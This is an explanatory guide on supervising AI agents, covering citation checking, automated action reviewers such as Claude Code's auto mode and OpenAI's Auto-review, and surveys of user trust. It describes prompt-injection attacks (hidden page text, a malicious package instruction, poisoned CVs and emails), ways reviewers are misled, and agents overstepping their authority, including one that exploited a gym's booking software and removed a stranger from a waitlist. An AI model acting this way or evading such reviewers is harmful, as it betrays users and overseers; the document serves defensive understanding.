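Links to sources protect only the readers who follow them. In a Reuters Institute survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original sources, according to Press Gazette. The Decoder reports 4% from the same survey, but that is a share of all respondents, most of whom presumably don't get news from chatbots.

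Recorded behaviour suggests that people check sources much less often than they say they do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing data from 2025 and found that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. Many of the searches were probably for trivial questions that needed no checking.

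In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants, which is the kind of task sources are supposed to help with. Even the highest click rate on sources, for ChatGPT, was only about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5. The study was preliminary and covered 2025 products.

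Checking may depend more on the person than on the question. In a six-question experiment, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that 82 participants consulted pages outside the chatbot for every question and 63 for none, with fewer people in between. Checking can also increase a little with practice. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from Asta, a research assistant whose citations open a card with the supporting excerpt. Users clicked on that evidence 27% more often by their fourth query than on their first.

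Showing the source passage makes an answer easier to check. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggested placing it next to the answer, so that readers wouldn't have to search a whole page for it. The software should copy the passage from the page, because a model that writes out a quotation from memory may get it wrong. Even a copied excerpt can leave out an exception stated in the next paragraph.

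### Checking a sample

Few people will check 40 citations, but many might check five. Suppose that four of the 40 are faulty. If the user picks *n* citations at random out of *N*, of which *K* are faulty, the chance of finding at least one fault is:

1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

The fraction is the chance that every citation in the sample is sound, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With *N* = 40, *K* = 4 and *n* = 5, that chance is 57%, so the check has a 43% chance of finding at least one fault. Checking 15 citations instead raises the chance of finding one to 86%.

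| Citations checked | 1 of 40 faulty | 4 of 40 faulty | 20 of 40 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 43% | 98% |
| 10 | 25% | 70% | over 99% |
| 15 | 38% | 86% | over 99% |

Five checks are enough to expose a report in which half the citations are bad, including some of the reports in the tests by Onweller and colleagues. They can't establish that a report is sound. If four of a report's 40 citations were bad, a user would have to check 21 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A sample of 15 would contain an average of only 1.5 of the four, so a user who found one could easily miss others. A single bad citation in a small sample is therefore a reason to distrust the rest as well as to correct that one.

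The calculation assumes that the user recognises every faulty citation they check. If they recognised only 54%, the rate at which Microsoft's participants caught wrong answers, the chance of finding at least one fault would drop from 43% to 25% with five checks and from 86% to 60% with 15. Comparing one sentence with one page is probably easier than the participants' task, so the actual chance may lie between the two figures in each case.

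### Checking the claims that carry the conclusion

Checking claims at random is as likely to catch a wrong founding date as a wrong premium. A user who only wants to know which policy to buy can do better by checking the claims that would change the recommendation if they were false. A comparison with 40 citations might contain six such claims, such as the three premiums and the three excesses.

Checking those six covers everything in the report that could overturn the recommendation. A random sample of six would include only 0.9 of them on average. A random sample of 15 would include 2.25 on average and take more than twice as long to check as those six.

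Random checks are still better for judging the report as a whole, because the important claims may not be typical of the rest. An agent might copy premiums accurately but make mistakes in everything else. Someone who plans to forward the whole report to colleagues could check the important claims first, then a few others at random.

The conclusion needs a separate check, because all six figures can be right even when the report calls a policy "the best" without mentioning that the policy excludes flood damage.

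### What neither method finds

Both methods start from what the agent wrote, so neither can reveal a source the agent left out. All 40 citations can be correct even if the agent missed a fourth insurer that offers the same cover for less. One Microsoft participant said they trusted the agent to have searched completely, but could check only whether particular facts were right.

To find omissions, the user has to check against an outside source, such as a quick search of their own or a consumer organisation's list of insurers. It also helps to ask the agent what it looked for and couldn't find. Participants in the Microsoft studies valued a display of this, but the agent's answer is another self-report and can only cover gaps that it recorded.

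A slanted report can also pass a citation check, because a planted or biased page does contain what the agent attributes to it. Singha Roy and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single misleading document led to false conclusions in the final report, and other work in which research agents gave one-sided answers to debated questions. The user can check who published the sources behind the recommendation and whether those sources are independent, since five websites that repeat the same press release amount to one source.

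### When checking takes longer than doing the task

Delegation saves time only if instructing the agent, checking its work and fixing its mistakes take less time in total than doing the task alone. Suppose that comparing three insurers by hand takes an hour and checking a citation takes two minutes. Checking all 40 citations would take 80 minutes, so a user who wants to check every one would finish sooner by doing the comparison by hand. Checking only the six decisive claims takes 12 minutes and looking for missing insurers takes another ten, so delegation still saves time if instructing the agent and fixing mistakes take less than 38 minutes.

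Checking a result takes as much work as the task itself when it requires the same pages. To verify the aquarium savings, a person has to open the price list, choose the right ticket types and do the sum again. In the last Microsoft study, many participants checked the result by doing the task themselves in the browser.

Some answers are much easier to confirm than to find. If the agent spends 20 minutes looking for an insurer that covers a thatched roof, the user can confirm the result by reading one clause. But the user can confirm a claim that contains "all", "none" or "cheapest" only by repeating the search. The agent can still be useful if the user will accept a good policy that may not be the cheapest.

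## Letting an automated reviewer approve actions

An automated reviewer checks each action when a permission prompt would otherwise appear, without needing the user's attention. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode has one safeguard for what the agent reads and another for what it does. Anthropic describes a sequence that comes down to four steps:

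1. The agent opens a web page, a file or an email. Before the contents enter its context, a detector scans them for text that tries to take control of the agent. If something looks suspicious, the harness adds a warning but still passes the text on.
2. The agent requests an action. As with manual approval, reading a file needs no review. Neither does editing one inside the project folder, because the user can inspect the edits afterwards.
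3. Most other actions go to the reviewer, a separate language model that compares the action with what the user asked for. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, it looks at the action again and reasons step by step.
4. An approved action runs. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

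The second look in step 3 prevents a lot of needless blocking. In a test on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two checks together blocked 0.4%. But the second look also lets through some actions it should block. On 52 real cases of overreach, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the pages the agent has read or the agent's explanations. Hostile text on a page and plausible excuses from the agent therefore can't influence the reviewer directly. Suppose a user asks for a draft, but a hidden sentence on a comparison site gets the agent to email an insurance policy to an unknown address. The reviewer receives only the request and the action, and the mismatch between them is reason enough to block the email.

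However, the reviewer can't check anything that only the page could confirm. If the agent is about to type the policy number into a quote form, the reviewer can't tell whether the insurer needs it, and the user's phrase "using my policy document" might look like permission. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. In one case, the reviewer treated a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

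Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep going without stopping for clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user may therefore lose some chances to correct a misunderstanding early.

### How OpenAI's Auto-review differs

OpenAI's Codex starts in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain folders and run commands but, by default, can't use the network. Actions inside the sandbox don't need approval. When the agent asks to do something outside it, such as open a new website, a second agent reviews the request instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that this changes who reviews the request but gives the agent no new permissions.

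OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's. It gets the agent's visible messages and tool results, including page text, and it can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. So it could confirm that an insurer's form has a field for a policy number, but hostile text on the same page can reach it too. When Anthropic tried giving its own reviewer this extra material, it became worse at catching overreach.

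After a refusal, the harness tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. Three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can override a refusal for one exact action, but the reviewer checks the second attempt and may refuse again.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user, but the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. This reduces interruptions from 720 to three. However, about 93% of the actions had no review, so the protection depends heavily on how little the agent can do inside the sandbox.

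In OpenAI's own tests on artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of injected actions that would have run hostile code, leaked secrets or uploaded data. Including other injected actions, such as deletions, lowers the second figure to 90.2%, although OpenAI considers many of the additional misses too minor to block.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview. In the launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company still recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can't damage anything important. OpenAI released Auto-review in April.

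*PSA* (Hall, 2026) reported that auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week. Its documentation now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor on all plans, from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. Users can still choose manual approval.

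Automatic approval is also used for browsing. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists it as the default in the browser extension's newer side panel. The reviewer checks consequential actions such as submitting a form, sending a message or downloading a file, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. The browser built into Cowork has the same safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*.

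Some browser actions have safeguards besides the reviewer. In every mode, Claude is supposed to ask before it enters potentially sensitive information into a website, and it isn't allowed to make purchases or create accounts. In the insurance task, Claude should therefore ask before entering the policy number, if the software recognises it as sensitive. Anthropic also advises users to watch closely, or to switch to manual approval, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

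By November, Anthropic had extended automated approval from single actions to finished code changes. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes a beta service that can approve these changes under a policy the team writes. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run it in an observation-only mode.

### Evidence from real sessions and hired attackers

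The tester study used planted commands. To get evidence from real work, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

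That looks like a reduction of about 60%, but users had chosen their own mode. Anthropic was advising people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so anyone who followed this advice put their riskiest work in the manual group. This could explain the whole difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the mode has no effect and that serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that touch live business systems and 1% of the others. If 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the auto-mode sessions touch such systems, the rates of serious harm are 6.3% and 2.4%, the same as Anthropic found.

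The real difference in the kind of work may be much smaller than that. The bias could even run the other way if people give auto mode longer jobs, which have more opportunities for harm. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the monitoring flags more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, that mode will look safer than it is. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity, but it would have to assign the modes at random to rule out either problem.

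Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that got past the reviewer, and Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. The share of all attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. The reviewer also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret, catching about half of those it had previously missed and missing about 2% of those it had previously caught. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% doesn't measure how often the reviewer would miss attacks in everyday use.

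Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that when the models browsed in auto mode, with both the detector and the reviewer running, no attacks by professional red-teamers succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. The same test shows that safeguards can become much less effective against newer attacks. Anthropic's best safeguards from November 2025 had looked strong in the company's test at the time, but they lowered the success rate of the newer attacks on Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

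### How much a person adds to the reviewer

It seems natural to combine the two checks and have a person approve each action as well. The tester study shows what this would have gained. Anthropic published enough counts to work out how often the reviewer and the testers made the same mistake:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
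| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The reviewer alone caught 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). Adding the testers raises the total by six, to 943 (89.6%). That gain of 0.6 percentage points would have required everyone to answer every prompt.

The gain is small mainly because the testers caught so little of anything. Their mistakes also overlapped with the reviewer's. If the two had been independent, the testers would have caught the same share of the reviewer's misses as of all the other commands, 13.6%. That would be about 16 of the 116, and the combined catch rate would be:

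1 − (1 − 0.890) × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 90.5%

The testers caught 5.2% of the commands that the reviewer missed and 14.6% of those it blocked. If the testers' mistakes were independent of the reviewer's, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Some commands probably looked harmless to both. The evidence is weaker if the vendor reused a small number of commands across many testers, since a single misleading command could account for many of the shared misses.

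What a second check adds depends on its catch rate for the first one's misses. If the first check catches a share *c* and the second catches a share *m* of what remains, together they catch:

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*

For Anthropic's testers, *m* was 5.2%. This result shows that a distracted person who reads the same command as the reviewer adds very little. It doesn't show that human review is useless, because a careful person who caught half of the reviewer's misses would raise the total from 89.0% to 94.5%.

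A user can do better than the reviewer by using information the reviewer lacks. If the user hasn't said that they want to keep the policy number private, the reviewer can't take that into account, but the user would recognise the problem at once if a prompt showed the number.

The order of the checks also matters, because a user who sees only the actions a reviewer finds suspicious can't catch the ones it missed, and may still approve those it flagged. In Yan's automated review group, people approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that were passed to them. Auto mode avoids some of this by blocking actions before it asks the user about them.

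The agent and its reviewer may also share weaknesses. Auto mode's reviewer normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, so a Sonnet 5 agent has a reviewer running on the same model. Withholding the agent's explanations stops the agent from persuading the reviewer, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that both have.

### Objections to automated approval

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, points out that a reviewer with an 89% catch rate still lets 11% of dangerous commands through. He accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, and the testers let 86.4% of the dangerous ones through. But people who no longer have to answer prompts may delegate more. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. At the rates in the tester study,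 an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before auto mode let more through than manual approval. For a careful user who catches 60%, fewer than four times as many would be enough.

Willison worries more about prompt injection. His example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second program before testing, and that program secretly steals data. Running it looks like an ordinary part of the job, and he isn't sure how any version of auto mode could recognise the danger. Anthropic's answer is that an attack has to get past the detector, mislead the agent, and then produce an action that the reviewer judges to be safe and in line with the user's request. Harmful actions that resemble the task could still get through. In the insurance task, filling in a fake insurer's quote form would look much like filling in a real one.

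In OpenAI's own account of Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands it should have stopped. They don't expect this kind of system ever to provide guarantees, and they warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

Most of the favourable evidence comes from the companies that sell the reviewers. Anthropic designed the tester study, graded the flagged sessions with a model and paid the outside companies. For Auto-review, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the result that suited them. Auto-review refused 99.3% of injected actions in OpenAI's main test, but reduced successful attacks by only about 70% in the Trajectory Labs test, which Anthropic commissioned. The two tests used different attacks and measured different things,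 so both figures could be correct.

Both companies have also published unflattering results, including Anthropic's 17% miss rate for overreach. Trajectory Labs and Apollo kept attacks secret from Anthropic. OpenAI has published Auto-review's code and standard policy, so outsiders can test it without permission. Willison still wants more independent confirmation, which is reasonable because many people now use this software by default.

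Users also find it hard to see how the reviewer reaches its decisions. In most Claude Code sessions, the only explanation for a block is now the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", which might give a hijacked agent fewer clues about how to get around the reviewer. Claude Code lists recent blocks, lets the user retry one with manual approval, and can print the full set of rules, though these are long and technical. Wrongly approved actions are the harder problem, because they go ahead in the same way as harmless ones. A user who has seen no trouble for a month can't tell whether the reviewer has been reliable or has missed something, so it is difficult to judge from experience how much to trust it.

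If the user types a limit into the conversation, such as "don't send anything", the reviewer treats it as a reason to block an action, even if its standard rules would allow that action. But it rereads the conversation each time it reviews an action instead of storing the limit as a rule. In a long session, the harness condenses older messages to save space and can drop the limit. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule, which the harness enforces separately, for anything that must never happen.

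People who rarely approve actions get less practice at it. The few requests that still reach them may come after the reviewer has blocked several actions, when something could well be wrong and they haven't been following the work. But the lost practice may not matter much, since Anthropic's testers got worse as they answered more prompts, and people pay more attention to warnings when they see fewer of them.

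But even when prompts are rare, most of them can be false alarms. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the reviewer blocks 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, as in Anthropic's earlier test. Out of 100,000 actions, it would correctly block 83 and wrongly block about 400. A user who found that about five in six blocks were false alarms might start approving the retries without reading them.

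## What users believe about the risk, and how they behave

How closely people supervise an agent depends partly on their beliefs about the risk, which may include how likely the agent is to be misled, how bad the result would be, and how likely they are to notice. These beliefs can be wrong in opposite directions. For example, someone may greatly overestimate the danger of theft and still be far too confident of spotting it.

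Researchers can directly measure whether people notice an attack by planting one in a realistic task and asking them afterwards whether anything seemed odd. They can only partly measure how likely an agent is to be misled, because nobody knows how often an ordinary user's agent comes across hostile text. Beliefs about severity are the hardest to check against data. A user can work out the worst case from the accounts the agent can access, but confirmed victims are so rare that there is no figure for typical damage.

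Users also find it hard to foresee how severe the harm could be. The Indian Express' *AI agents can do your tasks* describes an Australian man who asked his OpenClaw agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. Without his authorisation, the agent exploited weaknesses in the gym's software, reserved places weeks before bookings opened, and removed a stranger who was ahead of him on the list.

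### What people fear and what they would delegate

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks ordinary users whether they know what a prompt injection is. In interviews for *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, people worried that an agent might collect data without permission, collect too much of it, or make mistakes that expose them. One participant suspected that a travel site would use the agent's searches to gather personal information. These worries are mostly about companies, but an injection can come from anyone who can post a review.

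SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention, surveyed 2,026 US adults online in October 2026. According to The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*, the most common fears, at 20% each, were that a scammer would get into the agent or the user's accounts and that the agent would share information without permission. An injection could cause either, but so could a stolen password or an agent's error. These answers don't show how many people know that a web page can contain instructions that an agent might follow.

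How much people say they would delegate depends heavily on the question. In SEON's survey, 68% said they used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week. But when Ping Identity, which sells identity checks, surveyed consumers in 2026, only 5% were comfortable with AI acting with their approval, and 3% with AI handling routine transactions without final approval. Biometric Update's *Consumer trust in autonomous agents sinks following security incidents* reports that 56% in the same survey accepted AI for low-stakes support and 29% for recommendations. These four figures add up to 93%, so Ping Identity probably asked people to choose the most they would let AI do. If so, only 8% would let AI act at all. Many of SEON's respondents may have counted an ordinary chatbot as an agent.

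Surveys by a single research firm can also produce very different answers. PYMNTS Intelligence's *From Assistive to Agentic AI* surveyed 2,299 US adults in late 2025 and found that most were at least somewhat interested in assistants that shop or manage money on their own. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Money Prompt*, based on 31,447 responses over 13 months, reports that in July to September 2026 only 16% were interested in letting AI manage their money directly, down from 20% a year earlier. The 16% figure is probably closer to what people would do, because being "somewhat interested" in an assistant doesn't commit anyone to using it. Shopping follows the same pattern. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), half of Americans say they have bought something with AI's help, but 24% would let an agent both shop and pay.

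Records of what people delegate are more useful than statements of interest. The Indian Express summarises a study of hundreds of millions of interactions with Perplexity's Comet browser between July and October 2025. Users mostly gave its agent mundane jobs, such as researching and editing documents, searching for products and managing account settings. Personal use accounted for 55% of requests. These users were early adopters, so they may have been more comfortable with technology than most people.

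People also seem to find it safer to let an agent read than to let it act. PYMNTS Intelligence reports that more consumers are connecting AI assistants to their bank and card accounts, while fewer want AI to manage the money. An agent that can only read an account can't take money out of it, but if it also browses the web, instructions on a hostile page might cause it to disclose what it has read.

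People had similar risky habits with chatbots before the current agents appeared. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024 and analysed answers from the 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. Their questions included whether people gave the chatbot material written by others and whether they had connected it to other programs. Up to a third behaved in ways that might enable an attack. Half said they removed sensitive details before sharing text, but most didn't know that companies could use their data to train models. The survey covers chatbots from two years ago, and Grosse and Ebert stress that risky behaviour doesn't translate directly into harm.

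### How often people notice an attack

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) give the best comparison between what users believe and what was measured. They recruited 303 people online, nearly all regular users of AI. Before the experiment, 75.3% felt sure they could spot problems with AI.

Each person then did three tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a note hidden in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, an email got the agent to leak private information and delete the evidence. Participants didn't know the study was about security. Afterwards, they answered "Did you notice anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output?" Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

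| Warning | Share who noticed something |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 2.7% correctly described the attack. Even an alert that stopped people in the middle of a task left three-quarters reporting nothing unusual.

The comparison between warnings is less certain than the low rates. Li and colleagues say in one place that each group had about 100 people, but their results table gives 183, 60 and 60. With the table's numbers, the percentages fit counts of tasks rather than people (8.6% is 47 of 549 tasks).

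The 75.3% and the 8.6% also measure different things. The 75.3% is the share of people who felt confident about AI problems in general, and some of them may have been thinking of wrong facts or broken code. A stricter test would ask each person how likely they are to notice a hidden attack, then compare that estimate with their result. Li and colleagues also built the attacks to succeed nearly every time, and some left few visible signs. Every task contained an attack, so the study doesn't measure how often people would have reported something odd when nothing was wrong. But these limits don't make it likely that most of the confident participants were right about themselves.

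The public may be less confident than this sample. In SEON's survey, 43% said they lacked confidence in judging whether an agent's request was legitimate, and the figure was 61% among Baby Boomers.

Participants rated the attack on a medical report as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that people recognise danger without acting on it. However, participants gave the ratings after the tasks, so they may not have been thinking about the danger while they worked.

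There was no sign that technical expertise helped either. With the notice at the start, IT professionals noticed something in 6.8% of cases and other people in 9.6%. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox", but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### What software practitioners say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents for their work. The interviews took place between June and August 2026. The researchers then surveyed 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions and oversight. Respondents could choose several answers.

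| What practitioners reported | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Interrupting or redirecting the agent as it works | 69.2% |
| Checking the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Setting limits beforehand | 50.5% |
| Sometimes cutting or skipping review of the agent's reasoning | 42.1% |
| Letting the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Reviewing changes step by step | 30.8% |

Although 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said they read nothing when they had three hours to deliver some work.

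Of the 115 respondents, 73.0% believed they fully understood their agent's behaviour, and 62.6% sometimes doubted that it was doing what it claimed. These answers are compatible. One interviewee said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". He was willing to rely on the agent without believing its reports, which is reasonable if he checks the work some other way.

Nearly all practitioners (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. This preference makes sense for files they wrote themselves, but less so for a stranger's web page, which may contain a prompt injection. They were much stricter about private material, and 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

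The researchers recruited these professional programmers through personal contacts, Reddit and social networks, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented. Programmers can also run tests and restore earlier versions of their files. Someone whose agent has sent a policy number to a stranger has no comparable way to undo the mistake, so habits that work for code may not be safe for browsing.

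### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Usage logs avoid the problem of people describing themselves as more careful than they are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, at a time when the product asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had completed about ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

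Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every step and instead watch for moments that need them. That would be good calibration, since users would have learned which jobs the agent handles well and saved their attention for the others. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favorable reading, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The increase is four interruptions per 100 turns.

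Habit could produce the same figures. Someone who clicks "allow" hundreds of times may switch on automatic approval because the clicking is tedious. Interruptions would then rise even if the user's judgement had not improved, because with no requests to refuse, the user has to interrupt the agent to correct it. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

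Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These reasons don't suggest that many users were stopping something dangerous, although Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups, and doing too much could include overreach. They are mainly problems that a user can see. Users would have no visible reason to interrupt an agent that quietly leaked a file while doing the job well.

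The people in the comparison are also unusual. Anthropic included only users who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. That group excludes people who gave up earlier after a bad experience.

Anthropic's published figures don't show whether experienced users approve automatically mainly where the agent is reliable, or whether they interrupt mainly when something is going wrong. Without that evidence, readers can't tell whether these users have calibrated their trust or are acting out of habit. In Anthropic's later experiment, paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, which makes it more plausible that habit is at least part of the explanation.

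### The case that people trust agents too little

Caution also has a drawback, because people have to do any harmless task they refuse to delegate. In SEON's survey, 32% would not share any information with an agent, not even their location or calendar. The National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* cites a Pew Research Center finding that 51% of Americans had avoided AI chatbots, with privacy a leading reason.

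Anthropic argues that even programmers give agents less freedom than the models can handle. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Anthropic benefits when people delegate more, and success on hard tasks doesn't show that an agent can resist an attack.

Users can also worry too much about giving the agent the right instructions. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes people who hesitated over their first message for fear it would set off a lot of unnecessary work. Some typed only the first step of the task, and the agent treated it as the whole job.

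Delegating a task is worthwhile on average if the chance of a successful attack is below *B*/*L*, where *B* is the value of what delegating saves and *L* is what an attack would cost. Above that level, fear of attacks is a good reason to refuse. Suppose the insurance comparison saves half an hour, which the user values at £10. If the worst realistic result of an attack is £500 of trouble over leaked details, the break-even risk is 1 in 50. If the agent could also lose £10,000 from a bank account, the break-even risk falls to about 1 in 1,000.

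Even if one page in 100 contained a relevant injection and 5.83% of injections worked, an agent that read ten pages would have about a 0.6% chance of falling for one, or roughly 1 in 170. Under that pessimistic assumption, it is still worth delegating the comparison when an attack can do only £500 of damage, but not when it can cost £10,000. Someone who refuses one such low-damage task a week because of prompt injection gives up about 26 hours a year for little benefit. (The calculation leaves out ordinary mistakes and overreach, which may be better reasons to refuse.)

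People who refuse to give an agent their bank card don't necessarily trust it too little. Someone who lets an agent research products but pays for them personally gets much of the benefit while avoiding the largest loss. One consumer education specialist quoted in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* recommends this division. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that students' trust fell most when an action was both irreversible and visible to other people, which suggests that the students also considered the consequences of a mistake.

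The evidence for over-trust is stronger, at least on whether people notice danger. Li and colleagues measured what people missed, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The evidence for under-trust is mostly survey answers, with no measured risk to compare them with. It is most convincing for people who refuse even tasks where little could go wrong. Many people are also willing to try agents. CBS News reports that Meta's personal agent Muse became the most downloaded product in Apple's App Store soon after its release, while one security expert said he wouldn't trust any commercial agent with his email or bank details.

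The same person can be both too cautious and too trusting. They might refuse to let an agent summarise a harmless document, then connect it to their mailbox because they expect to notice any trouble. General advice to trust agents more, or to trust them less, would correct one of these mistakes and make the other worse.

### Why uneventful use is weak evidence

Experience may not correct these beliefs. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* found that users form their picture of an agent mainly from its results, and 31.8% of the surveyed practitioners said they supervised less once an agent had performed reliably. Judging an agent by its results works for errors that people can see, so someone who reads 100 drafts learns a lot about how well the agent writes. But rare harm usually won't show up in 100 runs, and hidden harm may not show up at all.

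As with hostile items, the chance that none of *n* independent runs causes harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the risk per run. If the user notices only a share *v* of the harms, the chance that they notice none is (1 − *pv*)ⁿ. The last column below uses *v* = 8.6%, the overall rate in the experiment by Li and colleagues when the only warning was one notice at the start.

| Risk per run | No harm in 100 runs | No harm noticed in 100 runs |
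|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 99.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 99.9% |

A hundred runs without harm give a user almost no evidence about whether the risk per run is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, even though they feel like a long record of safety. Suppose the user starts out thinking the two risks are equally likely. A hundred harmless runs are only 1.09 times as likely under the lower risk, so the user should now consider the lower risk 52% likely instead of 50%. If the user would notice only 8.6% of harms, a hundred runs with no noticed harm should raise that estimate to just 50.2%.

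A user would need about 3,300 harmless runs before the lower risk became 20 times as likely as the higher one, which would take more than three years at 20 tasks a week. If the user noticed 8.6% of harms, it would take about 38,700 runs, or 37 years. By then the developer would have replaced the model many times and attackers would have changed their methods, so the early runs would be weak evidence of the current risk.

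Visible failures have a much stronger effect on users. In the study by Li and colleagues, people who had had a bad experience with AI rated their trust at 3.65 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for everyone else, and said they checked its work more often. Their confidence in spotting problems was only slightly lower, at 3.96 compared with 4.11. News reports can have a similar effect. One interviewed practitioner became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Users may therefore become too relaxed after months without visible trouble, then too fearful after one frightening story, without learning the actual risk from either.

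One user can't tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 10,000, but many users together could, provided that they reported the harms they noticed and somebody published the count. If 10,000 people each completed 100 runs, the higher risk would produce about 1,000 harms and the lower about 100. Even if people noticed only 8.6% of them, they would notice about 86 at the higher risk and nine at the lower, which is enough to tell the two apart.

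## Limiting what the agent can read, hold and do

Users can limit the damage an agent's failure could do, even if they can't find out how often it will fail. An agent with no access to a bank account can't empty it, even when its user isn't paying attention. Permission prompts, watching the agent and final checks all depend on a person noticing something, while limits on what the agent can read, hold and do work the same way on the thousandth task as on the first.

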